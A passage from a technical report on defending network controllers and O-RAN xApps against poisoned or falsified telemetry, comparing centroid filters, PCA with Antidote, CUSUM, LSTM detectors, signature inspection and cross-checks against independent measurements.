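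The server also discards a lot of good data. With ten sites and *b* = 2, it discards four of every ten values it receives, even when every site is honest. These values come most often from the sites that differ most from the others, such as a stadium or a mountain road, so the shared model learns least about the conditions there.

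## Filtering data for a model that keeps learning

A model trained once on a cleaned dataset gets worse as the network changes. Operators add cells, subscribers buy new phones, and one popular game can move the evening peak. Researchers call such a change in the data "drift", and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent traffic. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to keep a network attack detector up to date, including retraining from scratch on each new batch, adjusting the existing model in small steps, and continual learning, which aims to learn new patterns without losing old ones. The filter has to change too, because one that compares new records with last year's traffic will reject more and more good data.

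When a model is retrained, every record the filter accepts helps define what it will accept next. An attacker can send values just inside the limit, wait for the limit to move, and then send slightly more extreme values that also pass. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* demonstrates this weakness in neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, so an attacker who fakes sensor signals during retraining can make a later attack pass as normal.

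### How accepted data moves the limit

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a filter simple enough for exact calculation. The filter keeps a running average *c* of the values it has accepted, and accepts a new value *x* if |*x* − *c*| ≤ *r*. Suppose it checks the delay on one link, its average covers *n* = 100 readings, *c* is 20 ms and *r* is 5 ms. It rejects a reading of 35 ms. To get that reading accepted, an attacker has to move the average to 30 ms, a shift of 10 ms.

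Assume the worst case, in which the attacker supplies every new reading. The most effective choice is always the highest value that still passes, *c* + *r*. If each new reading replaces an average one, the centre moves by

((*c* + *r*) − *c*)/*n* = *r*/*n* = 0.05 ms

per reading. A shift of 10 ms then takes 200 readings and a shift of 20 ms takes 400. At one reading a minute, the filter will accept 35 ms after 3 hours 20 minutes and 45 ms after 6 hours 40 minutes.

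A filter that keeps all its data is much harder to move, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. The steps are *r*/(*n* + 1), *r*/(*n* + 2) and so on, and after *k* readings they add up to about

*r* ln((*n* + *k*)/*n*).

The same two shifts now take about 640 readings, or 11 hours, and about 5,360 readings, or nearly four days. Doubling the distance now multiplies the number of readings the attacker needs by more than eight, whereas it doubled the number in the first case.

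A filter that keeps more readings also adapts more slowly to real changes. If the operator reroutes a fibre and the true delay rises from 20 to 24 ms, the filter that holds 100 readings moves its centre halfway to the new value in about 70 minutes. A filter that has kept a year of one-minute readings needs another year. Kloft and Laskov concede that keeping everything defeats the purpose of a method meant to adapt, and suggest a large but fixed *n* as a compromise.

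Neither version can adapt to a sudden change larger than *r*. If the true delay jumps to 30 ms and stays there, both filters reject every accurate reading and their centres never move. A patient attacker can still move this filter's centre to 30 ms in small steps. After a real jump, someone has to notice the run of rejections and reset the centre by hand.

Choosing more cleverly which old reading to discard doesn't help. Kloft and Laskov found that discarding the oldest reading, or a random one, lets the attacker progress at the same kind of steady rate as replacing an average one. They also tried discarding the stored reading most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 2 to 100 measurements per reading, the attacker still advanced steadily, and did so faster when each reading had more measurements. With many measurements, this rule was less secure than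 replacing an average reading. They kept *r* fixed throughout because an attacker could also poison a limit that adjusts itself.

### Limits on the attacker's share and on false rejections

An attacker rarely supplies all the data, and honest readings pull the centre back. Let ν be the contamination fraction of the incoming data, and *d* the distance the centre has moved so far. An average new reading pushes the centre outwards by ν*r*/*n* through the attacker's share and back by (1 − ν)*d*/*n* through the honest share. The two balance when

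*d* = *r*ν/(1 − ν),

and on average the attacker can't get beyond that point however long the attack lasts. In the earlier example of three compromised base stations out of 50, ν is 6% and the greatest average shift is 0.32 ms for *r* = 5 ms. At a share of 20% it is 1.25 ms, and at 50% it is 5 ms.

How much this protects depends on which readings the operator averages together. Three stations in 50 supply 6% of a pooled average, but a compromised router may supply every reading for its own link. If the filter has a separate centre for each link, ν is then 1 for that link and the bound no longer applies. Pooling readings across links restores the bound, but the filter then needs a wider *r* to allow for genuine differences between links, so it misses smaller errors.

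The formula also assumes that the filter accepts all honest readings. As the centre moves, some good readings on the far side fall outside the limit and stop pulling it back, which speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule: if the false rejection rate exceeds a ceiling α, the filter returns to a saved safe state. The greatest average shift is then

*r* × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

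For the three stations in 50, a ceiling of 1% gives 0.37 ms and a ceiling of 10% gives 0.91 ms. A low false rejection rate usually serves to avoid wasting good data, but here it also limits the damage an attacker can do. Kloft and Laskov report that tests on recorded web requests and real exploits confirmed their bounds.

In live data the operator can't tell which rejected readings were good, so the ceiling has to be checked indirectly. One option is to run the trusted reference set through the filter after each update and count the rejected items. This works until the network really changes. A filter that has correctly followed the change will then reject old reference data, exceed the ceiling and return to a state that no longer fits the network. The analysis doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the average of unpoisoned data stays the same. It also assumes that unpoisoned values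 are spread evenly on both sides of the centre in the direction of the attack. Delays tend not to be, because congestion can increase a delay far more than an idle link can reduce it.

### Gradual poisoning of a backbone detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, attacked a detector designed for real backbone networks. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic to overwhelm it. Every five minutes it reads the traffic on all the network's links. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), one of the spectral methods, to find the main patterns in a week of readings, and raises an alarm when a new reading has a large residual, the part those patterns don't explain. Each week it discards the readings it flagged and retrains on the rest.

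The attacker controls a router, or some customers' machines, at one site. Before the flood, the attacker sends useless traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take. A simple and effective method is to add chaff only when the link is busier than average, and to add more the busier it is. This increases the variation along the route until PCA treats it as one of the network's normal patterns, so the later flood leaves only a small residual.

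Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the full results. For the one-off attacks, the team used 2004 records from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites and 144 flows between them. They poisoned one week of training data and simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute interval of the next week. For gradual poisoning, which they call the Boiling Frog attack, they increased the traffic on the attacked links by a fixed percentage each week.

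Their defence, Antidote, keeps the weekly routine but looks for the patterns with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. It also centres the data on a median and uses medians to set the alarm threshold. The table gives the share of floods each detector missed.

| Poisoning | Ordinary PCA | Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67% | Overall performance similar to PCA's |
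| One week, 10% more traffic, attacker sees one link | 28% | About half of PCA's figure |
| One week, 10% more traffic, attacker sees all links and future traffic | 38% | Little effect |
| 2% more each week, after ten weeks | Over 50% | Under 20% |
| 5% more each week, after three weeks | 50% | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% more each week, after three weeks | Over 70% | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

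A one-off attack needed about 18% more traffic to hide half the floods. The gradual attack needed almost as much extra traffic by the end, since three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%. Its advantage was that no single week looked very different from the one before. Ordinary PCA rejected only about 5% of the chaff under the slower schedules. Under the 15% schedule it rejected much more at first, but after a month it had learned enough of the chaff to let most of the rest through. Antidote, by contrast, rejected more each week as the attack grew under the faster schedules. Under the two slowest, it rejected a steady 9% or so and its miss rate rose slowly.

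Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that keeping more patterns in ordinary PCA, a simpler fix, did not help against these attacks.

Antidote's figures may be too favorable. The chaff was designed to mislead ordinary PCA, and the most elaborate version was the least effective against Antidote, presumably because it was tailored so closely to PCA. Nelson leaves open how well an attack designed for Antidote would work. The reported false alarm rates are probably too low. To find intervals that were certainly good, the team chose those in which traffic stayed close to a smooth forecast, so the tests are a poor measure of how often either detector rejects a real but unusual surge.

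The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term drift. The team had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without an attacker. Nelson argues that if gradual poisoning succeeds on steady traffic, it can probably succeed on real data. That is reasonable for the attack but not for the defence, because Antidote's success on steady traffic doesn't show that it can distinguish slow poisoning from real growth.

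Nelson also measured how much the residual grows when one unit of traffic is added to a flow. On clean data, the typical value was above 1 for 99% of flows. It was consistently low for the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, so a flood there could go undetected even without poisoning. An operator can do this calculation in advance for any filter of this kind and add other checks on the flows where the filter is weakest.

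### Checking stored experience in reinforcement learning

A controller that uses reinforcement learning trains on records of its own decisions. Each record contains the state of the network, the action the controller took, the reward that followed, and the next state. Many systems keep these records in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that each update of a continually trained intrusion detector uses such a buffer as trusted data, so a single corruption carries over into later updates.

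If the controller adds one record to its buffer at each training step, trains on 256 records drawn at random, and discards the oldest when the buffer is full, it will use each record 256 times on average, whatever the buffer's size. A false reward also affects the values of other states. These methods calculate a state's value by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a false bonus of 10 can add 9 to the value of the state one step earlier and 8.1 to the one before that.

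Each part of a record can have its own check. The last column is as important as the others because it lists good records that would fail the check.

| Part of the record | What to compare it with | Good records that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| State | The "next state" in the preceding record from the same cell | Records on either side of a lost report |
| Action | The log of commands sent, and the base station's settings read back afterwards | Commands that the base station refused or applied late |
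| Reward | The reward formula applied again to the raw counters | Records from periods when a counter restarted or a reading came late |
| Next state | Effects the action should have had, such as a moved phone appearing in its new cell | Handovers that really failed |

For example, a reward might equal a cell's throughput in Mbps minus 10 for each dropped call. Over one second, the cell's byte counter rises by 25,000,000 and one call drops. The throughput is 25,000,000 × 8 bits per second, or 200 Mbps, so the reward should be 190. If the stored reward is 240, the operator can replace it with 190 and keep the rest of the record.

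The comparison needs some tolerance. If the controller reads the counter 20 ms late, the throughput is off by about 2%, or 4 Mbps, so a tolerance of 5 would avoid rejecting most records with timing errors. But it would also let an attacker add 5 to the reward every time the controller moves a phone to a particular cell, and over thousands of records the controller would learn to prefer that cell. Timing errors go in both directions and largely cancel out, so the operator should also average the differences separately for each action. A steady +5 will stand out in that average even though each record passes.

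Recalculating the reward catches changes made after the counters were read, for instance by a malicious xApp that can write to the shared database. This only works if the raw counters are stored where the xApp can't reach them. If the attacker controls the base station that produces the counters, the recalculated reward will match the false one. Chaff also passes all four checks, because the traffic and its effects are real.

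Records that fail these checks shouldn't all be deleted. A failed handover contradicts the action's expected result, but the controller learns from it not to attempt that handover again. If the filter removes such records, the controller will overestimate the action's value. Setting doubtful records aside until someone can compare them with the base station's logs adds some delay but avoids that bias.

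### Telling drift from poisoning

Widely available drift-detection software raises an alarm when the data or the model's errors change, whether or not poisoning is the cause. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested drift detection on models that learn continually from the traffic of connected devices. When the attack flipped the labels on training samples, the detector's alarms never coincided with a poisoned sample. When the attack added noise to the samples, they rarely did. Matching alarms to individual samples is a strict test, since a drift detector usually reacts only after several errors. Even so, an operator who relies on drift alarms to reveal poisoning may miss it.

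The drift detector can also be a target. Most detectors treat drift as independent of the model in use, as *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains, but an attacker studies the model and chooses changes that exploit it. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for a malware classifier have a different effect on the drift detector working alongside it, so evidence that a model resists an attack doesn't establish that its drift detector will too.

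Three further tests use information that ordinary drift detectors ignore. One checks whether independent sources show the same change. If more people really are using a cell, the router behind it will carry more traffic too, whereas a forged report from the base station will change only that station's figures. Rubinstein and colleagues left forged router reports out of their attack because inconsistencies with neighbouring sites could expose the compromised router. The chaff they used instead would have passed the test, since every uncompromised counter along the route would have recorded it. The test also gives misleading results when two supposedly independent sources share the same faulty software.

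It also helps to check which stations report a change. If delays rise at three of 50 base stations but not at similar stations nearby, those three deserve a closer look. But many legitimate changes are local too, such as when roadworks send drivers past a different cell. A software update can alter the counters on every station from one vendor overnight, and an intruder in that vendor's supply chain would leave the same pattern. An attacker who spreads small changes over many stations avoids this test.

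The remaining test uses a frozen copy of an older model, which no recent data has influenced. The operator collects a fresh trusted sample, for example by driving a test phone around the area, and checks how well the old model predicts it. If the old model still does well, the network has probably not changed much, and a large shift in the ordinary telemetry is suspicious. If it does badly, the network has really changed and the controller needs new data. The sample must be recent, because an old model will do well on data from its own time. However, a test drive covers few places and hours, so it can miss local drift and local poisoning. The frozen model may also contain a backdoor, which ordinary test data won't trigger.

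Real drift and poisoning can also happen together. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject data during a genuine change, so that the model adapts too little, too much or in the wrong direction. All three tests would then correctly detect that the network has changed, so the size of the change is more informative. If the test drive shows that a new cell has taken 10% of its neighbours' traffic but the neighbours' own reports show 25%, the operator should accept the direction of the change but question its size.

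Slow poisoning is easiest to see over a long period. Traffic that grows by 2% a week barely changes from one week to the next, but it is 22% higher after ten weeks. Comparing each new model with a frozen one from several months ago shows the total change, and the operator can require a person to approve further adaptation once that total passes a set limit. Legitimate growth will also reach the limit, and the person will have to judge it with the same imperfect tests. Holding new records back for a week or two before training allows time for slow checks to finish and for intrusions to be discovered. However, the controller then relies on outdated data, which may be harmless in a quiet month but harmful just after a new cell opens.

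## Checking live measurements against their own history

A filter that checks live telemetry on the near-real-time RIC has to judge each reading within 10 milliseconds to a second, before the controller acts on it. The easiest check is to compare the reading with what the same phone, cell or link reported a moment earlier.

### Predictions and residuals

The filter uses earlier values to predict the next one, then calculates the residual, which is the reported value minus the predicted one. A simple predictor keeps a running estimate and moves it by a fixed share of each residual. If the estimate for a cell is 100 Mbps, the cell reports 110 Mbps and the share is 0.2, then the residual is 10 Mbps and the next prediction is 102 Mbps.

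The Kalman filter improves on this in two ways. It calculates the best share from how noisy the measurements are, and it predicts with a model of the system that includes the controller's latest command. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) applies the filter to industrial control systems, but the command matters in a network too. After a steering xApp moves twenty phones out of a cell, the cell's throughput should fall, and a predictor that ignores the move would flag an accurate report of the drop.

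When a report contains several measurements, Murguia and Ruths combine their residuals into one number,

*z* = *r*<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>*r*,

where *r* is the list of residuals and Σ records how much each one normally varies and which ones vary together. Suppose throughput and block use have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above their predictions, *z* is about 1. If throughput is one standard deviation above and block use one below, *z* is 20. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is.

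The simplest detector flags any reading whose residual or *z* is above a limit. It tests each reading separately, so it misses a small error that persists.

### Adding up small differences

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the readings have been above normal:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − mean − *k*).

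Here *x*(*t*) is the new reading and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S* can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise. The filter raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen limit, then resets *S* to zero.

For example, a measurement might have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, with *k* = 5 and an alarm when the total reaches 50. If an attacker adds 10 to every report and there is no noise, each report adds 110 − 100 − 5 = 5 to the total, which triggers the alarm after ten reports. A rule that flags only values more than three standard deviations above the mean, or above 130, would never detect this shift. The table shows other lasting shifts, again without noise.

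| Lasting shift | Added to the total per report | Reports until the CUSUM alarm | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 6 | 1 | 50 | Never |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | Never |
| 20 | 15 | 4 | Never |
| 40 | 35 | 2 | First report |

The simple rule detects a large jump faster, and both methods take little enough computation to run together. The shift of 5 never accumulates because *k* cancels it exactly. By default, the statistics software JMP sets *k* to half the shift the user wants to detect, so a shift of 10 gives the 5 used here. A smaller *k* catches smaller errors but lets ordinary noise build up.

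This formula detects only increases. An attacker who wants extra capacity for a phone would report less throughput than the phone has, so the filter also needs a second total that adds mean − *k* − *x*(*t*) each time. With both totals running and the settings above, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 good readings between false alarms. At one report a second, that is one false alarm about every eight minutes for one measurement from one phone. The three-standard-deviation rule would give a false alarm about every 370 readings. It would also take an average of 44 readings to detect a shift of 10 in noisy data, compared with about ten for CUSUM. In this case, CUSUM rejects less good data and reacts faster to a small lasting error.

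Those averages assume that readings follow a bell curve and that each is independent of the last. Phone traffic usually comes in bursts, for example when a video player downloads several seconds of video at once. Runs of high readings are therefore normal, and false alarms would be more frequent than those averages. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

CUSUM can also run on the combined number *z*, subtracting a single allowance at each step instead of the mean and *k*. Murguia and Ruths warn that if this allowance is too small, the total will reach the alarm threshold even without an attack. The average of *z* on good data equals the number of measurements, so with six KPMs the allowance must exceed 6. A lasting shift of one standard deviation in one of six unrelated measurements raises that average only from 6 to 7, while *z* normally varies by about 3.5 either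 way. Keeping a separate total for each measurement is therefore a better way to find a small error in one of them, though *z* is better for finding values that don't fit together.

An attacker who knows the settings can avoid both alarms. In the example, if the true value is steady at 100, always reporting 105 keeps the total at zero. Murguia and Ruths call this a zero-alarm attack. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) recommends it as a benchmark because it lets operators calculate the worst lasting damage an undetected attacker can do. With only the three-standard-deviation rule, the attacker could report 130 forever. Adding CUSUM cuts the lasting error from 30 to 5. CUSUM alone would allow a single report of 154, which takes the total to 49, but the three-standard-deviation rule would catch it.

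A predictor that adapts quickly can undo this protection. Suppose the filter replaces the fixed mean with the running estimate described earlier, which moves by 0.2 of each residual. When false reports of 110 begin, the residuals shrink from 10 to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 as the estimate moves towards the false value. The running total of these residuals, each reduced by *k*, peaks at about 9.5 and falls back to zero, so the alarm never sounds. An operator can prevent this by making the estimate move more slowly, or by freezing it while the total is rising. If the estimate is frozen, though, the filter will keep raising alarms after a real change until someone resets the estimate.

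### From a run of reports to a verdict

CUSUM needs someone to choose the mean, the allowance and the limit. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads items in order and keeps a memory of them, can instead learn a rule from examples. Two studies led by researchers at the University of Surrey used one to detect falsified KPMs. Their detector works as follows:

1. It gathers the most recent records from one phone. Each record has eight values: the time, the phone's identifier, and the throughput, resource blocks used and packets per second in each direction.
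2. The network reads the oldest record and stores a list of numbers as its memory.
3. For each later record, it calculates weights between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the memory to pass on. If one stored number is 2, the new information is 1, and the weights for keeping and adding are 0.9 and 0.5, the number becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3.
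4. After the last record, a final layer converts the output into a probability that the run is benign and a probability that it is poisoned.
5. The detector gives the run the more probable label.

Training on correctly labeled runs adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable. The detector therefore learns the difference between genuine runs and the particular tampered runs in its training data. It doesn't predict the next value and calculate a residual.

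### Two tests on emulated mobile networks

For *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi and colleagues emulated 50 phones and three base stations for three hours and recorded each connected phone once a second. Half the phones were in a slice for ordinary mobile broadband, and the other half were in a slice for traffic that needs low delay and high reliability.

To make the tampered data, they chose some phones and periods at random. For each chosen phone, they calculated the averages and covariances of its six measurements, multiplied both by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and replaced the real values with random ones from the resulting normal distribution. With a factor of 1.5, a phone that averaged 20 Mbps would appear to average 30 Mbps.

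The detection rate ranged from 62% to 99%. It rose with the length of the run and with the amplification factor, and longer runs also reduced false rejections. Length probably helps for the same reason as in CUSUM, since ten high readings in a row are rarely due to chance, while a single one may be. Smaller factors were harder to detect but would probably do less harm. Each check took 40 to 50 ms on a desktop computer. The team considers this fast enough for near-real-time control, but it is too slow for the fastest loops.

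Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, then turned the detector into an xApp. They ran it on FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC, with the same numbers of phones and base stations and runs of ten records. They trained the model on 80% of an earlier emulated data set with injected anomalies, then altered live reports on their way to the RIC. The xApp stored benign records in a shared database for other xApps and sent the rest to a unit that drops the data, blocks its source or reports the problem, depending on the operator's policy.

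| Amplification factor | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

The time per record fell to 0.15 ms. Much of the drop probably comes from processing many phones' records together and from using a smaller network. The layer sizes in *KPI Poisoning* imply roughly 518,000 adjustable parameters, while the later LSTM had 131,076.

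The team also measured how long the safeguards delayed the data for an xApp that detects radio units switching on and off to cause floods of handovers. The delay averaged 7.3 ms with 50 phones and 76.7 ms with 500, with maximums of 8.1 and 79.5 ms. Nearly all of it came from the LSTM, which takes 0.15 ms per record, or 75 ms for 500 records. The xApp runs in one-second cycles and is idle for much of that time, so it started later but still finished in time. If the delay keeps growing in proportion to the number of phones, it would fill the whole second between reports at about 6,700 phones. An operator could divide the work among several servers or use a faster model.

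The same study compared the LSTM with three alternatives. The first, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), is a simplified variant of the LSTM. The second, a Transformer, compares all the records in a run with one another. The third, a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), slides small pattern detectors along the run and can process different parts of it in parallel.

| Model | Parameters | Time per record |
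|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 131,076 | 0.15 ms |
| GRU | 89,732 | 0.13 ms |
| Transformer | 71,812 | 0.14 ms |
| 1D-CNN | 34,436 | 0.05 ms |

All four networks had detection rates above 97.9%, and false rejection rates were typically no higher than 0.07%. The 1D-CNN was three times as fast as the LSTM but rejected more good data than the LSTM or the GRU. The team chose the LSTM because it had the lowest false rejection rate. A rate of 0.07% instead of 0.01% could mean throwing away seven times as many good records. The four designs are very different but did almost equally well, which suggests that the injected values were easy to recognise. The choice of network may therefore matter less than the kind of data it has to detect.

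### Searching messages for known attacks

Besides false measurements, a compromised base station can send correctly formatted E2 messages that exploit a bug in the RIC's software. Alimohammadi and colleagues built an inspector to detect these messages where they enter the RIC. It searches the raw bytes of each E2 message for signatures, patterns that identify known attacks, before other software decodes the message.

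They tested it with signatures for 100 attacks from CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The emulator connected four E2 nodes, two of them malicious, and half of the malicious nodes' messages contained a signature. The inspector found every signature, but this was guaranteed because the emulator inserted exactly the patterns the inspector checks for.

The tests were more informative about speed. The inspector took 0.13 ms on average, and 0.68 ms at most, to process messages carrying KPM reports. The setup message a node sends when it connects is much larger, about 25 kilobytes, and took 17 ms on average and 67 ms at most. That delay matters less because setup happens outside the regular control loop. The tests didn't measure how often the inspector would drop a harmless message.

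Signature matching misses attacks that aren't on the list, and an attacker may get a known attack through by changing its pattern but keeping its effect. The team suggests that language models or similarity searches could recognise such variants, but they would have to run after decoding and would take longer. Signature matching also can't detect a false measurement, because the message carrying it is as valid as one carrying an accurate measurement.

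### How much the detection rates show

The Surrey-led studies show that an LSTM can run fast enough for many control loops and can recognise one kind of tampering, but they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who chooses the false values to suit a purpose. Both studies trained and tested the detector on amplified values. The second tested it on a fresh stream of reports, which is a better test than held-out records from the original run, but the method of tampering was the same.

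That method always inflated the measurements. *KPI Poisoning* gives the example of an xApp that allocates resource blocks, where an attacker does harm by under-reporting throughput or the number of blocks in use. Neither study tested such reductions. The amplification also raised all six measurements by the same proportion, so the ratio of throughput to block use stayed roughly the same. Changing only one of them would produce a different pattern, and the detector had no examples of it.

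If the false values were independent random draws, as the description suggests, they probably also jumped more from one second to the next than genuine readings do. The network may have learned to recognise these jumps instead of the inflated level. An attacker could avoid these jumps by multiplying each genuine reading by 1.3, which preserves the pattern of rises and falls. The time and the phone's identifier are also a concern, because a network can learn which phones were tampered with in training, which doesn't help it assess a phone it has never seen.

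The very low false rejection rates also come from unusually clean data, because the emulator left out radio effects such as fading, interference and the changes in signal as a phone moves. On a real network, a phone's throughput can drop sharply within a second when the bus it is on turns behind a building. Alimohammadi and colleagues treat such variation as a robustness problem, not a security one, and point to separate work on models that tolerate distorted reports. An operator would find the two hard to separate, because a filter that mistakes fading for tampering withholds good data just when the phone may need a handover. The false rejection rate on a live network would therefore probably be higher than the emulator's 0.01%.

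No test included a slow attack or one designed to avoid the detector. The team acknowledges that a detector trained on unrepresentative data may miss slow poisoning. An attacker who raises the reported throughput by 1% every ten seconds reaches a factor of 1.5 in about seven minutes, and any ten consecutive records would show only a small change. The detector might still notice the final level, but nobody has tested this. A CUSUM with a fixed mean would accumulate the difference as soon as it exceeded *k*.

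Neither study compared its network with a method as simple as CUSUM. If a phone averages 20 Mbps with a standard deviation of 4 Mbps, amplification by 1.2 shifts the average by one standard deviation, which CUSUM with the earlier settings would detect in about ten reports. Detecting a factor of 1.5 would take about three. Real traffic is burstier than this example, and the LSTM may well do better on it, but the published results don't show how much of its detection rate an operator could get with CUSUM alone.

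### Where to place the check

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, measured the damage a malicious xApp can do by overwriting records in the RIC's database. The reports arrived unaltered over E2, and the xApp then rewrote them through the shared data layer, the interface that lets xApps read and change stored records. A check on reports as they arrive can't detect changes made after they are stored.

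The target was an xApp that uses KPMs to detect whether a jammer is interfering with the network. Its neural network takes four measurements over 15 time windows as input, or 60 numbers in total. The attacker knew the neural network completely and could calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number would make "no interference" more likely. Changing the numbers in those directions cut the xApp's accuracy from 97.9% to 3.7%. If the xApp misses the jammer, the phone keeps sending at the highest data rate instead of adapting to the interference. More blocks of data then reach the base station with errors, and throughput falls.

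Chiejina and colleagues defended the model instead of the data. They used distillation, which trains a second copy of the network on the first copy's softened probabilities, and accuracy recovered to 98.3%. However, Khoja (2026), in *Black Box Evasion Attacks on Data Driven Open RAN Apps*, reports an attack that defeats distillation without access to the model's internals. Khoja also found that an attack that calculated a new change for each record was sometimes too slow, and the xApp read the genuine data first. An attack that prepared a single reusable change in advance was more effective. Shortening the time between writing and reading a record would therefore help only against slower attacks.

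The table compares the possible positions for a check.

| Position | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Where E2 messages enter the RIC | Known malicious patterns | False values in valid messages; later changes to the database |
| Before reports enter the database | False values from base stations or the E2 link | Later changes to the database; raw reports that xApps read directly |
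| When an xApp reads a record | All of these, if the false values look abnormal | Any xApp that doesn't use the check |

The detector xApp from the second Surrey-led study works in the middle position. Other xApps read the records it approves from the database, but the operator can let very time-sensitive ones take raw reports straight from E2, which avoids the delay of up to 80 ms but loses the protection. The study lists xApps that inject false data among its threats, but its tests altered reports only on the way to the RIC, and it assumes that the platform is trustworthy.

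Checking data when it is read covers changes made in the database, but it also exposes the check to whatever a malicious xApp has written there. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, tested this with signalling messages instead of KPMs. They altered five stored messages by swapping letters for near-identical characters from other alphabets, replacing a Latin "C" with a Cyrillic one, for example. All ten versions of an existing anomaly detector crashed at the first altered message because these characters were new to its encoder. Error handling would prevent the crash, but if it skips the unreadable message, the attacker still avoids the check.

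The same team tried a general-purpose language model as a replacement. It processed each message in 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, but its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.09 and 0.32 out of 1. For numerical telemetry, a filter can take the simpler precaution of rejecting any reading that is not a number within its field's permitted range.

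Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, tested a defence against an xApp that alters measurements while the system is running. The defence combines anomaly detection over sequences with the output of several neural networks. One attack reduced the target's accuracy from 92% to 16%. The defence restored it to as much as 84%, which still left the error rate at least twice what it was before the attack. Under another attack, the defence raised accuracy from around 10% to 93%.

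An operator could also keep checking records before they enter the database, and have the detector add a digital signature and timestamp to each batch it approves. Other xApps could then recognise an altered or outdated batch. The detector would also sign any false values it had missed.

Checking the xApps themselves partly helps. In runtime attestation, the RIC regularly has an xApp calculate a fingerprint of its program in memory and compares it with that of a trusted copy. This can expose code inserted after installation. Alimohammadi and colleagues measured an overhead of about 0.67 ms per megabyte of program, and *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) also reports an overhead of milliseconds. Attestation doesn't detect an xApp that was malicious from the start, because it matches its trusted copy, and a compromised xApp might keep a clean copy of its program to use when the RIC requests a fingerprint.

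Where to place the check also depends on who runs the equipment. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on traffic steering in networks that several operators share, where one operator's controller may depend on another's cells. In such networks, only the receiving side can be relied on to run the check, because the other operator could switch off or falsify a check at the source.

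The operator could build a CUSUM into each xApp that can't wait for the LSTM. It needs only a few additions and comparisons per reading, and it would run on the values the xApp is about to use, whether they came from the database or directly from E2. It would miss a brief change meant to affect a single decision, so the three-standard-deviation rule should run beside it. A small change to a single reading could still pass both checks.

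## Checking live inputs against independent measurements

A reading can be wrong and still look normal for the link or phone that reported it. For example, a reading of 40 Gbps between two cities might be correct on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and the link's history wouldn't show the difference. Krentsel and colleagues reviewed the post-mortem reports for all major outages from 2019 to 2024 in one operator's wide-area network, identified in their conference slides as Google's. They traced over a third of the outages to controller inputs that didn't match the state of the network. Their system, CrossCheck, compares each input with measurements taken elsewhere in the network at the same time.

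### Why fixed checks missed the errors

The operator already had rules for rejecting bad inputs. Some caught impossible values, such as a topology with more routers than the network has. Others caught values that were unlikely given past experience.

One outage followed an update that introduced a timing bug into the programs that read router telemetry in some regions. The programs stopped waiting for every router to respond, so their regional maps left out much of the real capacity. Another program joined these maps into a global topology that lacked about a third of the network's capacity. The controller accepted this topology after checking that neither it nor any of its regions was empty. The controller then couldn't fit all the demand into the capacity shown in the topology, which led to throttled traffic and congestion.

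Suppose three regions each have 30 Tbps of capacity, and the bug reduces each report to 20 Tbps. Both checks pass, although the reported total has fallen from 90 to 60 Tbps. A rule that rejects any drop of more than 20% would catch this, but it would also reject a true report after an earthquake cut a third of the cables.

More detailed rules didn't solve the problem. Before another outage, the operator had a check that no metropolitan area was missing all its routers. The check didn't catch a bug that removed a large share of the routers, but not all, from many areas at once.

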